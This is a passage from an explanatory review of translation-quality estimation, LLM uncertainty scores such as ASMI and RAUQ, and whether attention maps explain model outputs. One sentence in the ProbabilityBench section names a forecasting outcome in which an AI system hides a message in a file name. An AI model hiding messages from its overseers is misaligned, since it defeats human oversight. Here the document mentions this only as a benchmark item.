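Most current systems use a separate model to judge the translation. Trained estimators such as COMET-Kiwi start from a pretrained multilingual language model, which developers train further on human-rated translations to predict a rating from the source and the translation alone. Other systems prompt a general language model to rate a translation, list its errors or choose the better of two translations. All of these methods also work on translations from a closed chatbot.

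*FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on the tenant's task, using about 1,600 pairs of English-to-Chinese translations and another 1,600 pairs of Russian-to-Chinese translations. Three people judged each pair without seeing a reference. The table shows how often each method ranked the majority's preferred translation higher, excluding pairs that people judged equal.

| Method | English to Chinese | Russian to Chinese |
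|---|---|---|
| COMET-Kiwi XXL, trained estimator | 61.4% | 61.2% |
| MetricX-24 XXL, trained estimator | 61.6% | 67.1% |
| GEMBA-MQM, language model that lists errors | 41.5% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one overall comparison | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, three comparisons (FiRE) | 65.3% | 70.1% |

FiRE has the model compare the translations separately for faithfulness, fluency and style. The translation that wins on more criteria wins overall, and faithfulness decides most ties.

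Agreement of 61 percent corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.23, and 70 percent to 0.40. Both are clearly better than the 2017 attention score, but the tenant would still make the wrong choice in about a third of cases. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer methods, since today's translations are closer in quality and harder to tell apart. The language model's advantage over trained estimators depends on the data. On an English-to-German set, FiRE with a different model agreed with human judgments 66.3 percent of the time, compared with 67.9 percent for the best trained estimator.

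The method that lists errors did worse than random guessing. A likely reason is that it often finds the same errors, or none, in both translations, and a tie counts as a miss. It also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than DeepSeek-R1, so part of the gap is due to the model rather than the method.

Language model judges can be biased by the order of the translations and by which model produced them. When Gao and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, FiRE with DeepSeek-R1 reached the same overall verdict only 76.5 percent of the time. A user can run both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie, which doubles the number of judgments. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 also favoured translations by earlier versions of themselves more than people or other judges did. This bias is the more serious problem for the buyer because it favours the same system on every sentence and so does not average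 out.

Some translation systems already choose their output by comparing candidates in pairs. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models generate several translations of each passage, then judge them two at a time, and selected the translation with the most wins. On the previous year's data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately and taking the best, but it takes more model calls than scoring each candidate once.

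### Scores in the WMT competitions

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly competitions for translation systems and for the methods that evaluate them. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but older metrics that use a reference still beat them at scoring individual segments, which are usually sentences or short passages. Averaging could explain this difference, since a judge's random errors on single segments tend to cancel out over thousands of them. Finding the exact errors in a translation remained difficult.

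*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use quality estimation to choose among their own candidate translations, and said that a human ranking would replace it. If a system writes 20 equally good translations of each sentence and submits the one an estimator scores highest, random errors in the scores with a standard deviation of 5 points will make the highest score about 9 points too high on average. If the organisers then rank systems with the same estimator, this system gains about 9 points over one that submits its first attempt, although its translations are no better. The estimator is still useful for choosing a translation, but it can't fairly compare the system that used it with others.

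Evaluation is also becoming cheaper. *Hy-MT3* (2026) gives the subtitle of the 2026 evaluation task's findings, published in October, as "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to produce a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation in one pass. At the system level, the models' scores correlated more strongly with human judgments than those of conventional neural metrics and fine-tuned models. A law firm or hospital could run such a model on its own machines without sending confidential text to a provider. But these correlations measure how well the models compare whole translation systems, which is the buyer's task, and the 2025 results are a reason not to assume the same success on single sentences.

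### Asking a model about its own translation

The tenant could also ask the chatbot which words of its translation are doubtful. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, June 2026) tested this on translations from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese by two open models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B. People had already marked the errors in these translations. The researchers asked each model either to list doubtful passages or to rate its confidence in every word or token, using a number or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". They didn't tell the model that the translation was its own.

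Unlike the three tasks above, this one ranks the words within a translation. The table shows F1 for finding wrong tokens, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong and the share of wrong tokens that a method flags. It also shows expected calibration error (ECE), for which lower is better.

| Signal | F1, Aya 23 | F1, Llama 3 70B | ECE, Aya 23 | ECE, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
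| Random guessing | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Token entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| List of doubtful passages | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Every signal beat guessing, but none was good enough to rely on. A method would get an F1 of 0.17 if it flagged half of the wrong tokens and nine out of ten of its flags were false alarms. The scores are low partly because errors were rare. Judging by the F1 of random guessing, which roughly equals the share of wrong tokens, only about 4 to 6 percent of the tokens were wrong.

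Labels for words worked best on Llama and worst on Aya, so a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Asking for numbers added little precision, because both models answered only in multiples of 0.1, and Aya's answers for words were almost always multiples of 0.2. Both models date from 2024, and the study left out closed models because of the cost, so current chatbots may do better.

Stated confidence and token probability were nearly unrelated. The correlation was strongest when the models stated a number for each word, but even then the average rank correlation was only 0.13 for Aya and 0.16 for Llama. Since the two signals found errors about equally well, they may be finding different ones, and a combination, which Marashian and colleagues didn't test, might catch more than either does alone.

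## Whether the scores flag wrong answers to open questions

The tenant's German sentence contains everything that a good English translation should convey, so low attention to a source word can reveal an omission. If a translation system ignores "Kaution", for example, the English will probably leave out the deposit. But the question about Canada's prime minister in 1920 doesn't contain its answer, so a chatbot can attend closely to both "Canada" and "1920" and still answer "Mackenzie King", because the error comes from its training.

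If the tenant pastes in an encyclopedia article on Canadian prime ministers along with the question, the answer is in the prompt, and the model only has to find and copy it. Researchers call such an answer grounded. Without the article, the model has to recall the answer from its parameters. Grounded answers rely largely on attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. For recalled answers, attention heads help extract knowledge stored in the feed-forward networks.

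In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) used this difference to predict that a score that tests how an answer depends on attention heads would help find errors in grounded answers but lose its advantage on recalled ones.

### Switching off attention heads

Attention-subnetwork mutual information (ASMI) tests how much an answer's token probabilities change when some attention heads are switched off. It doesn't use attention weights. The model first writes its answer with greedy decoding, and the method then recomputes the token probabilities of that answer 40 times. In each pass, every head in one layer, about 60 percent of the way through the model, has a 15 percent chance of being switched off. Several heads often carry the same information, so the probabilities of a well-supported answer should hardly change, while those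 of an answer that depends on one or two heads will change when those heads are off.

For each token, the method measures how much the passes disagree:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/S) · Σₛ H(pₛ)

Here pₛ is the model's distribution over next tokens in pass s, p̄ is the average distribution over all S passes, and H is entropy.

Kim and colleagues describe an error on BabiQA, a set of short artificial stories with questions about them. The model confidently answered "bedroom". Most passes repeated this, but a minority gave the right answer, "garden". Suppose that 34 of the 40 passes gave "bedroom" 0.95 and "garden" 0.05, and the other six gave them 0.10 and 0.90. The average distribution is then 0.82 to 0.18, with an entropy of 0.47. The entropies of the single passes average 0.22, so MI is 0.25. MI would be 0 if all 40 passes had given "bedroom" 0.95, or if all had given it 0.50, because MI measures only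 disagreement between passes, not doubt they share.

The main version, Sem-ASMI, lowers the score when the passes differ only between similar tokens, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", and averages the result over the answer.

Kim and colleagues tested four base models with four to eight billion parameters. CoQA, SQuAD and BabiQA supply a text with each question. They used TriviaQA without documents to test recall. The prediction rejection ratios (PRRs) below are averages of their results over the four models.

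| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA, recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| RAUQ | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| RAUQ with token entropy | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Sem-ASMI | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The last column shows that plain sequence probability ranks recalled trivia answers fairly well, and that switching off heads does no better. It doesn't show that recall errors are easier to find, because PRRs from different datasets aren't comparable.

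The results for grounded answers are mixed. On BabiQA, one model, Llama 2 7B, lowered Sem-ASMI's average, with a PRR of 0.27 against 0.58 for sequence probability. Switching off heads barely changed that model's output, so right and wrong answers both scored close to zero. The best version of ASMI tied with or beat the best competing score in eight of the 12 combinations of model and grounded dataset, but its lead was statistically significant in only three.

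The clearest evidence for the prediction comes from SQuAD questions asked both with and without the passage. With the passage, Sem-ASMI and sequence probability were statistically tied. Without it, Sem-ASMI's PRR was lower by 0.054, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.021 to 0.088. The questions were the same, so a difference between datasets can't explain the change.

### RAUQ's results on questions

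RAUQ combines token probabilities with the attention from each answer token to the one before it. *Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the RAUQ paper, averaged RAUQ's PRR over seven question-answering datasets.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Falcon 3 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.396 | 0.358 | 0.421 | 0.392 |
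| Sequence probability | 0.347 | 0.329 | 0.361 | 0.345 |
| Best score from repeated answers | 0.330 | 0.356 | 0.375 | 0.358 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.254 | 0.281 | 0.291 | 0.320 |

Among the scores computed from repeated answers, Degree Matrix worked best for Qwen and Semantic Density worked best for the other three models. Both compare the meanings of sampled answers.

RAUQ came first on all four models, but it still misses many errors. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Averaged over rejection rates from zero to 50 percent, 60 percent of the kept answers are right with random rejection and 81 percent with ideal rejection. A PRR of 0.40 corresponds to 68.5 percent, and 0.35 to 67.5 percent. RAUQ's lead over sequence probability would then mean about one more right answer per hundred kept, and nearly a third of the kept answers would still be wrong.

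The averages also include multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. On Llama, RAUQ's PRR was 0.522 for trivia, 0.364 for TruthfulQA and 0.241 for medical questions. Scoring answers by selected heads' attention to the preceding token, without token probabilities, did slightly worse than rejecting answers at random on TruthfulQA (−0.025) and the medical questions (−0.113).

Kim and colleagues got less favourable results for RAUQ. On CoQA and TriviaQA, its standard version scored 0.02 to 0.08 below sequence probability for all four models. The version that uses token entropy roughly matched sequence probability. Answers to these questions are short, so RAUQ has few attention weights between answer tokens to use. The median was four tokens for the one model whose answer lengths they report. RAUQ's advantage seems to depend on the models and questions.

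### Cheap scores for recalled answers

Comparisons like these are more reliable when all the methods run in the same software, because shared code removes differences in implementation, though it can't remove a bias in the grader. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, put about 30 methods into one open library and compared them on 11 tasks, including question answering, translation and checking single claims. They report that scores based on the token probabilities of one output often perform on par with methods that take far more computation. None of the methods they list uses attention weights, but the RAUQ and ASMI studies later used the same library for their comparisons.

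The best method also depends on the size of the model. According to the LM-Polygraph study, P(True), in which a model judges its own answer, did better than sequence probability in earlier work on models with 70 billion parameters or more. On the small base models that Kim and colleagues tested, P(True)'s PRR on TriviaQA ranged from −0.11 to 0.39, far below that of sequence probability.

For short answers, the model's confidence in its first token may be enough to flag errors. *The First Token Knows* (2026) compared confidence scores for three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, which answered 1,000 questions from memory from each of TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. First-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning between sampled answers and 0.700 for the model's stated confidence. Measuring agreement also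 takes several times as much computation. First-token confidence performed best in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

This makes sense for names like "Mackenzie King", where the first token almost determines the rest. But a model that begins with "Arthur" can still go wrong by writing "Balfour" next.

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities work better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can change with how researchers measure it, even when the answers stay the same.

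### Confident errors

A cautious user acts only on confident answers, so the errors among those answers do the most harm. To examine these errors, Kim and colleagues took the half of Qwen3-4B's answers with the higher sequence probabilities. They then discarded either the half of these with the highest Sem-ASMI scores or the half with the highest token entropy.

| Dataset | Errors in the confident half | After discarding by Sem-ASMI | After discarding by entropy |
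|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA, recalled | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

More than a third of the confident trivia answers were wrong. Switching off heads detected more of the confident errors than entropy did when the model had a text to work from, and slightly fewer when it had to recall the answer. Either way, the answer rate fell to 25 percent. Adding Sem-ASMI to a combination of sequence probability and entropy did not change the results over the full range of answer rates.

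The researchers tested whether Sem-ASMI contains information about errors that sequence probability and entropy lack. They removed the part of the score that the other two could predict. The remainder had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.60 in five of six grounded cases, a small gain. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.49 and 0.51 for the two models tested, which is chance level.

Other parts of the model might contain more information about whether an answer is correct. In their survey, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers on graded answers to predict correctness from four sets of information, each adding to the last. The first set contained the meanings of the greedy answer and 20 samples. The next three added token probabilities, hidden states, and the contributions of individual attention heads and feed-forward networks, in that order. The AUROCs below are for two chat models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama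 3.1 8B.

| Information available | TriviaQA, Qwen | TriviaQA, Llama | PopQA, Qwen | PopQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| Also hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 |
| Also single heads and networks | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 |

Information about individual heads added at most 0.006 here, and it made the result slightly worse for Qwen on PopQA. Attention may still be related to errors, because a hidden state is the sum of the contributions from the heads and feed-forward networks, so a classifier that uses the hidden state already has much of the same information.

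The classifiers became worse at finding errors as the model's confidence rose, whichever information they had. Part of this decline probably comes from the measure Liang and colleagues used, the area under the precision-recall curve, whose chance level falls as errors become rarer. Hidden states helped most with confident errors, which supports examining a model's internal state when its answers all agree. None of the four ready-made scores tested did better than the classifier with the corresponding information, and a simplified version of RAUQ fell furthest short.

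### Separating doubt from error inside the model

If a model had an internal signal of being wrong that was separate from its signal of being unsure, that signal could reveal confident errors. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for one using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary of many thousands.

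The study used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and measured uncertainty as the entropy over the four options. It classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the rest. An uncertainty feature is more active in uncertain right answers than in confident right answers. An incorrectness feature is more active in confident wrong answers than in confident right answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, 700 features met only the uncertainty condition, 255 met only the incorrectness condition, and 102 met both.

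The incorrectness features predicted correctness hardly better than chance, and switching one off changed accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points on average. Switching off a single uncertainty feature could lower accuracy by as much as 10 points.

Patel and colleagues switched off 55 of the 102 shared features, which raised accuracy from 61.9 to 63.0 percent and cut the mean entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. They present this as an improvement, but it could harm someone who relies on the model's confidence, because the model still got 37 percent of the questions wrong and its confidence in its answers was now much higher. When the team chose features only for their effect on entropy, entropy fell by almost as much, but accuracy dropped by 10.8 points.

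The shared features helped predict errors. A classifier using three of them had an AUROC of 0.787. Answering only when the classifier gave at least a 60 percent chance of being right raised accuracy from 62 to 81 percent, with 53 percent of questions answered. About 690 of the 3,709 remaining answers were wrong. The entropy over the options had a higher AUROC, 0.805, so it would probably select answers at least as well, and it needs no autoencoder or training.

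The researchers also gave the model a fifth option, "I don't know". It then answered 91 percent of the questions with an accuracy of 63.7 percent. At a similar answer rate of 90 percent, accuracy with the classifier was 66.0 percent. The classifier therefore has an advantage, but a much smaller one than the 81 percent suggests.

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct phenomena inside the model, but their evidence is fragile. When they split the questions at the median entropy instead of leaving out the middle half, only 7.5 percent of Llama's incorrectness features kept that label, and most of the others were reclassified as shared. The experiments also didn't include free-text answers.

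### Several right answers and unclear questions

Scores can also flag right answers. Suppose someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert, and a model is equally likely to name any of ten suitable animals. Each answer has a probability of only 0.1. If ten samples name ten different animals, semantic entropy is at its maximum, just as it would be for ten different wrong answers. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because "camel" and "scorpion" mean different things.

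An unclear question can have the reverse effect. If the tenant forgets to mention Canada when asking who was prime minister in 1920, a model might assume the question is about Britain and answer "David Lloyd George" every time. Semantic entropy would be zero, although the tenant wanted the name of Canada's prime minister.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three related questions to measure both effects. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has several right answers and accepts any of them. The third lacks a detail that a person would need to answer it. They tested 16 scores on five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. These are some of the mean PRRs.

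| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.596 | 0.422 | 0.447 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores performed worse in both harder settings. The performance of stated confidence dropped most on questions with several right answers, but the size of the drop varied a lot between models. It dropped sharply for Llama 3.3 70B but remained competitive for GPT-4.1. On questions with one right answer, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a PRR of 0.855, about twice that of Llama 3.1 8B.

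The results for unclear questions depend on a strict grading rule. The grader counted a request for clarification as right and any answer as wrong, and the models almost never asked for clarification. Some of the answers counted as wrong would have satisfied a user whose meaning the model had guessed correctly.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem. According to Goloburda and colleagues, it shows that scores can do little better than chance on ambiguous questions and gives a theoretical explanation. The PRRs in the table are well above zero, so the scores failed only partly on the questions tested there.

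No formula that uses only the probabilities of a model's answers can remove the problem entirely. Suppose the answers are split evenly between "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians". That split is ideal if the request was to name one faction from the English Civil War. If the question was which faction Oliver Cromwell fought for, the same split shows that the model doesn't know. The score has to be the same in both cases unless it also takes into account how many right answers the question allows.

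### Confidence in single claims

A long answer usually contains both true and false claims, so a single score for the whole answer can't show a reader which parts to distrust. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, had models split their own long answers into short claims of one piece of information each. Each model then received its complete list and gave each claim a confidence from 0 to 100, after a sentence or two of reasoning. These stated confidences worked better than both P(True) and scores based on token probabilities.

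Goren and colleagues used the confidence to make doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. A model unsure that someone was born on 3 March 1920 can still write that the birth was in the 1920s. They measured the information in a claim c as

I(c) = 1 − ln n_c / ln n

where n is the number of entities of that kind in the database Wikidata and n_c is the number for which the claim would be true. Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" has a value of 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and has a value of 0.28.

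Five models, including GPT-5.2, wrote biographies and other factual texts, and an automated checker searched Wikipedia for evidence. For the same amount of information kept, making claims vaguer left fewer errors than deleting them. The models' stated confidence was still sometimes far too high, as in this biography of the film director George Cukor by the open model gpt-oss-20b.

| Confidence required | Unsupported claims | Information kept |
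|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 100% |
| 75 | 38.2% | 68.2% |
| 98 | 16.7% | 17.9% |

With a required confidence of 75, the text still gave Cukor's year of death as 1993, ten years too late. With a required confidence of 98, one claim in six was unsupported, although the stated confidence implied at most one in fifty. The checker also counted a claim as unsupported if it found no evidence on Wikipedia, so a few of these claims may have been true.

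Goren and colleagues chose a threshold using graded answers to 30 percent of the prompts and a procedure related to conformal prediction. The resulting error rates were close to their targets on average but varied somewhat because the datasets were small.

### Recent closed models

The tests of attention-based scores on questions used open models, because users can't get attention weights from closed ones. Most of the evidence for recent closed models is about stated confidence.

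Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, compared the probabilities that 16 models report with exact ones. They built simulated worlds in which they could calculate the chance of every outcome. One memo describes a paper submitted for peer review, and its chance of acceptance is 0.860. Each model had 25 other memos with known outcomes to learn from. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an exact probability p and a reported probability q, it is

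KL = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when the two are equal. For the memo above, it is 0.07 for a reported probability of 0.70 and 0.25 for one of 0.99, so overconfidence increases it. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest mean divergence on peer review. Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on loan defaults and on whether an AI system had hidden a message in a file name.

With these memos, a model predicts yes-or-no outcomes from incomplete descriptions, so even a perfect forecaster would remain uncertain. A factual question, such as whether Arthur Meighen was prime minister in December 1920, has a fixed answer, and the difficulty for a model is recognising when its memory is wrong. A model could therefore do well on these memos and still make confident errors about facts.

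There is less evidence on how often such models answer wrongly when they should decline. The four 2025 frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA answered too often when the penalty for errors was high, but newer models may behave differently. Accurate models also need larger tests because they make few errors. Claude Sonnet 5 got only eight of Meyer and colleagues' 99 TriviaQA questions wrong. At that rate, comparing confidence scores on 400 wrong answers would take about 5,000 questions.

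## Whether attention shows why the model answered as it did

Researchers often draw a head's attention weights as a map of the prompt, with darker shading for larger weights. Suppose the tenant's chatbot wrongly answers "Mackenzie King", and the map is dark over "Canada" and "prime minister" but pale over "1920". The map doesn't establish that the model named the wrong person because it made too little use of the year.

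The conclusion that attention shows why a model answered as it did rests on four premises: attention moves information between tokens, a larger weight moves more of it, the weights of many heads and layers can be combined into one map, and the information moved by attention caused the output. If all four hold, the map is a faithful explanation, meaning that it identifies what caused the output. An explanation that just makes sense to a person is only plausible. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, point out that a wrong output can also have a faithful explanation, so faithfulness is separate from correctness.

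*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two checkable conditions. An explanation's scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of an intervention such as deleting a word. Training must also have prepared the model for that kind of intervention. If an explanation implies that deleting "1920" will lower the probability of "Mackenzie King" by 0.30, and the probability falls by 0.28, the explanation meets the first condition at a tolerance of 0.05. But if the model was never trained on questions with missing words, the fall may only be a reaction to unusual input.

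### A large weight can move very little

Attention does move information between tokens, and Liang and colleagues explain that nothing else in a standard transformer can.

The weight is only one of two factors in what a head carries, however. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the vector of token j as it enters the layer. The function f turns it into a value vector and applies the head's output matrix. Token j therefore contributes aᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ), and the length of this vector depends on both factors.

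Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their transformed vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 3). Their contributions are then (0.09, 0) and (0, 0.3), so the token with the lower weight contributes more than three times as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, an encoder model. Its heads give large weights to the separator that marks the end of a passage, but the separator's transformed vectors are short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words. This explains how an attention sink can take most of a head's attention yet barely change the hidden state. BERT also had shorter vectors for common words. A word's rarity correlated at 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so a map of the weights would show almost none of this effect.

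Length can mislead as well, because contributions of (0, 0.3) and (0, −0.3) cancel out.

Contributions also match translated words to their sources more accurately than weights do. The researchers trained German-to-English transformers, used each measure to identify the German word behind each English word, and compared the results with reference alignments. The table shows error rates for the best layer, in percent.

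| Attention taken from | Largest weight | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The step that writes the English word | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The next step, when that word is the decoder's latest input | 29.8 | 25.0 |

The choice of step mattered more than the choice of measure. In one example, while the decoder wrote "student", its early layers attended to the German word for "a", the English word it had just written. An attention map of the tenant's translation could therefore wrongly link "deposit" to "Die". This hardly affects coverage scores, because they add up attention over all steps, and a shift of one step barely changes the totals.

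### Deeper layers attend to mixtures

By the second layer, the vector at the position of "1920" also contains information that the first layer added from other positions. An attention map still shows any attention to this position as attention to "1920".

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose tracing attention back to the original words. Their attention rollout averages the heads in each layer. It also accounts for the hidden state that each position carries forward from the previous layer, by giving it half of the total weight:

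A(l) = 0.5 · W(l) + 0.5 · I

R(l) = A(l) · R(l − 1), with R(0) = I

W(l) holds the attention weights of layer l, and I is the identity matrix. R(l) gives the estimated share of each original token at each position after layer l.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, "Canada", "1920" and a question mark. In the first layer, "1920" gives 0.8 of its attention to "Canada" and 0.2 to itself, and the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the question mark gives 0.9 to "1920" and 0.1 to "Canada". Under rollout, "1920" gets 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and "Canada" gets 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.23. Rollout therefore weights the two words almost equally, while the second layer's map favours "1920" by nine to one.

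A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each word to the output.

Abnar and Zuidema tested these methods on a small six-layer encoder that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured how much the probability of the right verb form changed. The table shows the mean rank correlation between these changes and each attention measure.

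| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention was a good guide only in the first layer. Tracing helped a lot here but much less on DistilBERT, a sentiment classifier. There, no method had a correlation above 0.14 with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Rollout also ignores vector lengths and treats every head alike. Without a correction, both tracing methods would favour early tokens in a decoder-only model, because every later position can attend to them.

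Combining attention across heads is no more reliable than combining it across layers. García Gilabert and colleagues removed 64 heads from their translation model without loss of quality, even though those heads had supplied 36 percent of the source sentence's coverage. More than a third of what a coverage map would have shown was therefore unnecessary for translation quality, at least while the other heads remained.

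### Facts that no map shows

A complete record of the information attention moved would still omit what the feed-forward networks added. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) cites work by Meng and colleagues that traced factual associations in GPT models mainly to the feed-forward layers.

When the tenant asks about Canada's prime minister in 1920, attention heads may carry "Canada", "prime minister" and "1920" to the end of the prompt, where feed-forward networks help turn the combination into a name. Two models could have identical attention maps even if one answered "Arthur Meighen" and the other "Mackenzie King", and neither map would show why one answer was wrong. This limitation matters less for grounded answers.

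### The dispute over recurrent models

The best-known experiments on attention as explanation date from 2019 and mostly used recurrent networks, an older design. These networks process a text word by word, and each word's vector also contains information about the words around it. An attention layer then averages the vectors, and a classifier uses the average to classify the text.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a decision, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. The Kendall correlation between the weights and the effect of leaving out each word was about 0.3 on film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 on newsgroup posts. When the network processed each word separately, agreement with gradients was much higher, at about 0.65 on the film reviews, which suggests that the low agreement was largely due to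 the network mixing information between words.

Jain and Wallace also argued that different attention weights should lead to a different decision. In one negative film review, the network attended to "waste", in "what a waste of time", and gave the review a score of 0.01. They then looked for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the score almost unchanged. They found a set that put the attention on "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. In their view, "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the decision.

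For example, suppose the classifier applies σ, the logistic function that SAT Probe also uses, to a weighted average of three words' values, −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Whatever the attention weights, the average is between −4.7 and −4.5, so the score is between 0.009 and 0.011. The weights hardly matter because the network has already encoded the negative classification in all three words' values.

In some cases, however, moving a network's attention did change the output, such as when the network had classified a hospital note as indicating diabetes. This was probably because a few words in the note were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

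Serrano and Smith removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. It kept its decision for at least 84 percent of the test documents in each of four datasets. They then removed items one by one until the decision changed. Ranking the items by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking them by attention weight. Still, removing the item with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, so they called attention a noisy guide to importance.

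Removal tests can miss words that the network used. If a question contains both "goalkeeper" and "penalty", either word may be enough to classify it as sport. Removing one would then leave the decision unchanged, even though the network used both. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that such repetition probably explains part of their result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's search was too unconstrained because it chose new weights for each text separately, without the parameters that normally compute them. A network that reduces a 179-word review to a single number can reach that number in many ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

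One way to test whether a network needs attention at all is to give every word the same weight. On two news datasets, this lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so those datasets can't show whether attention explains the networks' answers.

For a fairer version of the search, they trained a second network to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. It minimised

L = TVD(ŷ₂, ŷ₁) − λ · KL(a₂ ‖ a₁)

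The first term is the total variation distance between the two networks' predictions, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the networks' attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards a larger divergence.

Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that this search found less extreme alternatives than the original search did, but their full results support Jain and Wallace more than this emphasis suggests. On film reviews, one alternative network's attention differed from the original network's by an average of 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69, and its F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original network.

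They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. They reasoned that if the alternative weights were equally good explanations, those weights should be equally useful to this network. The table shows the network's F1.

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
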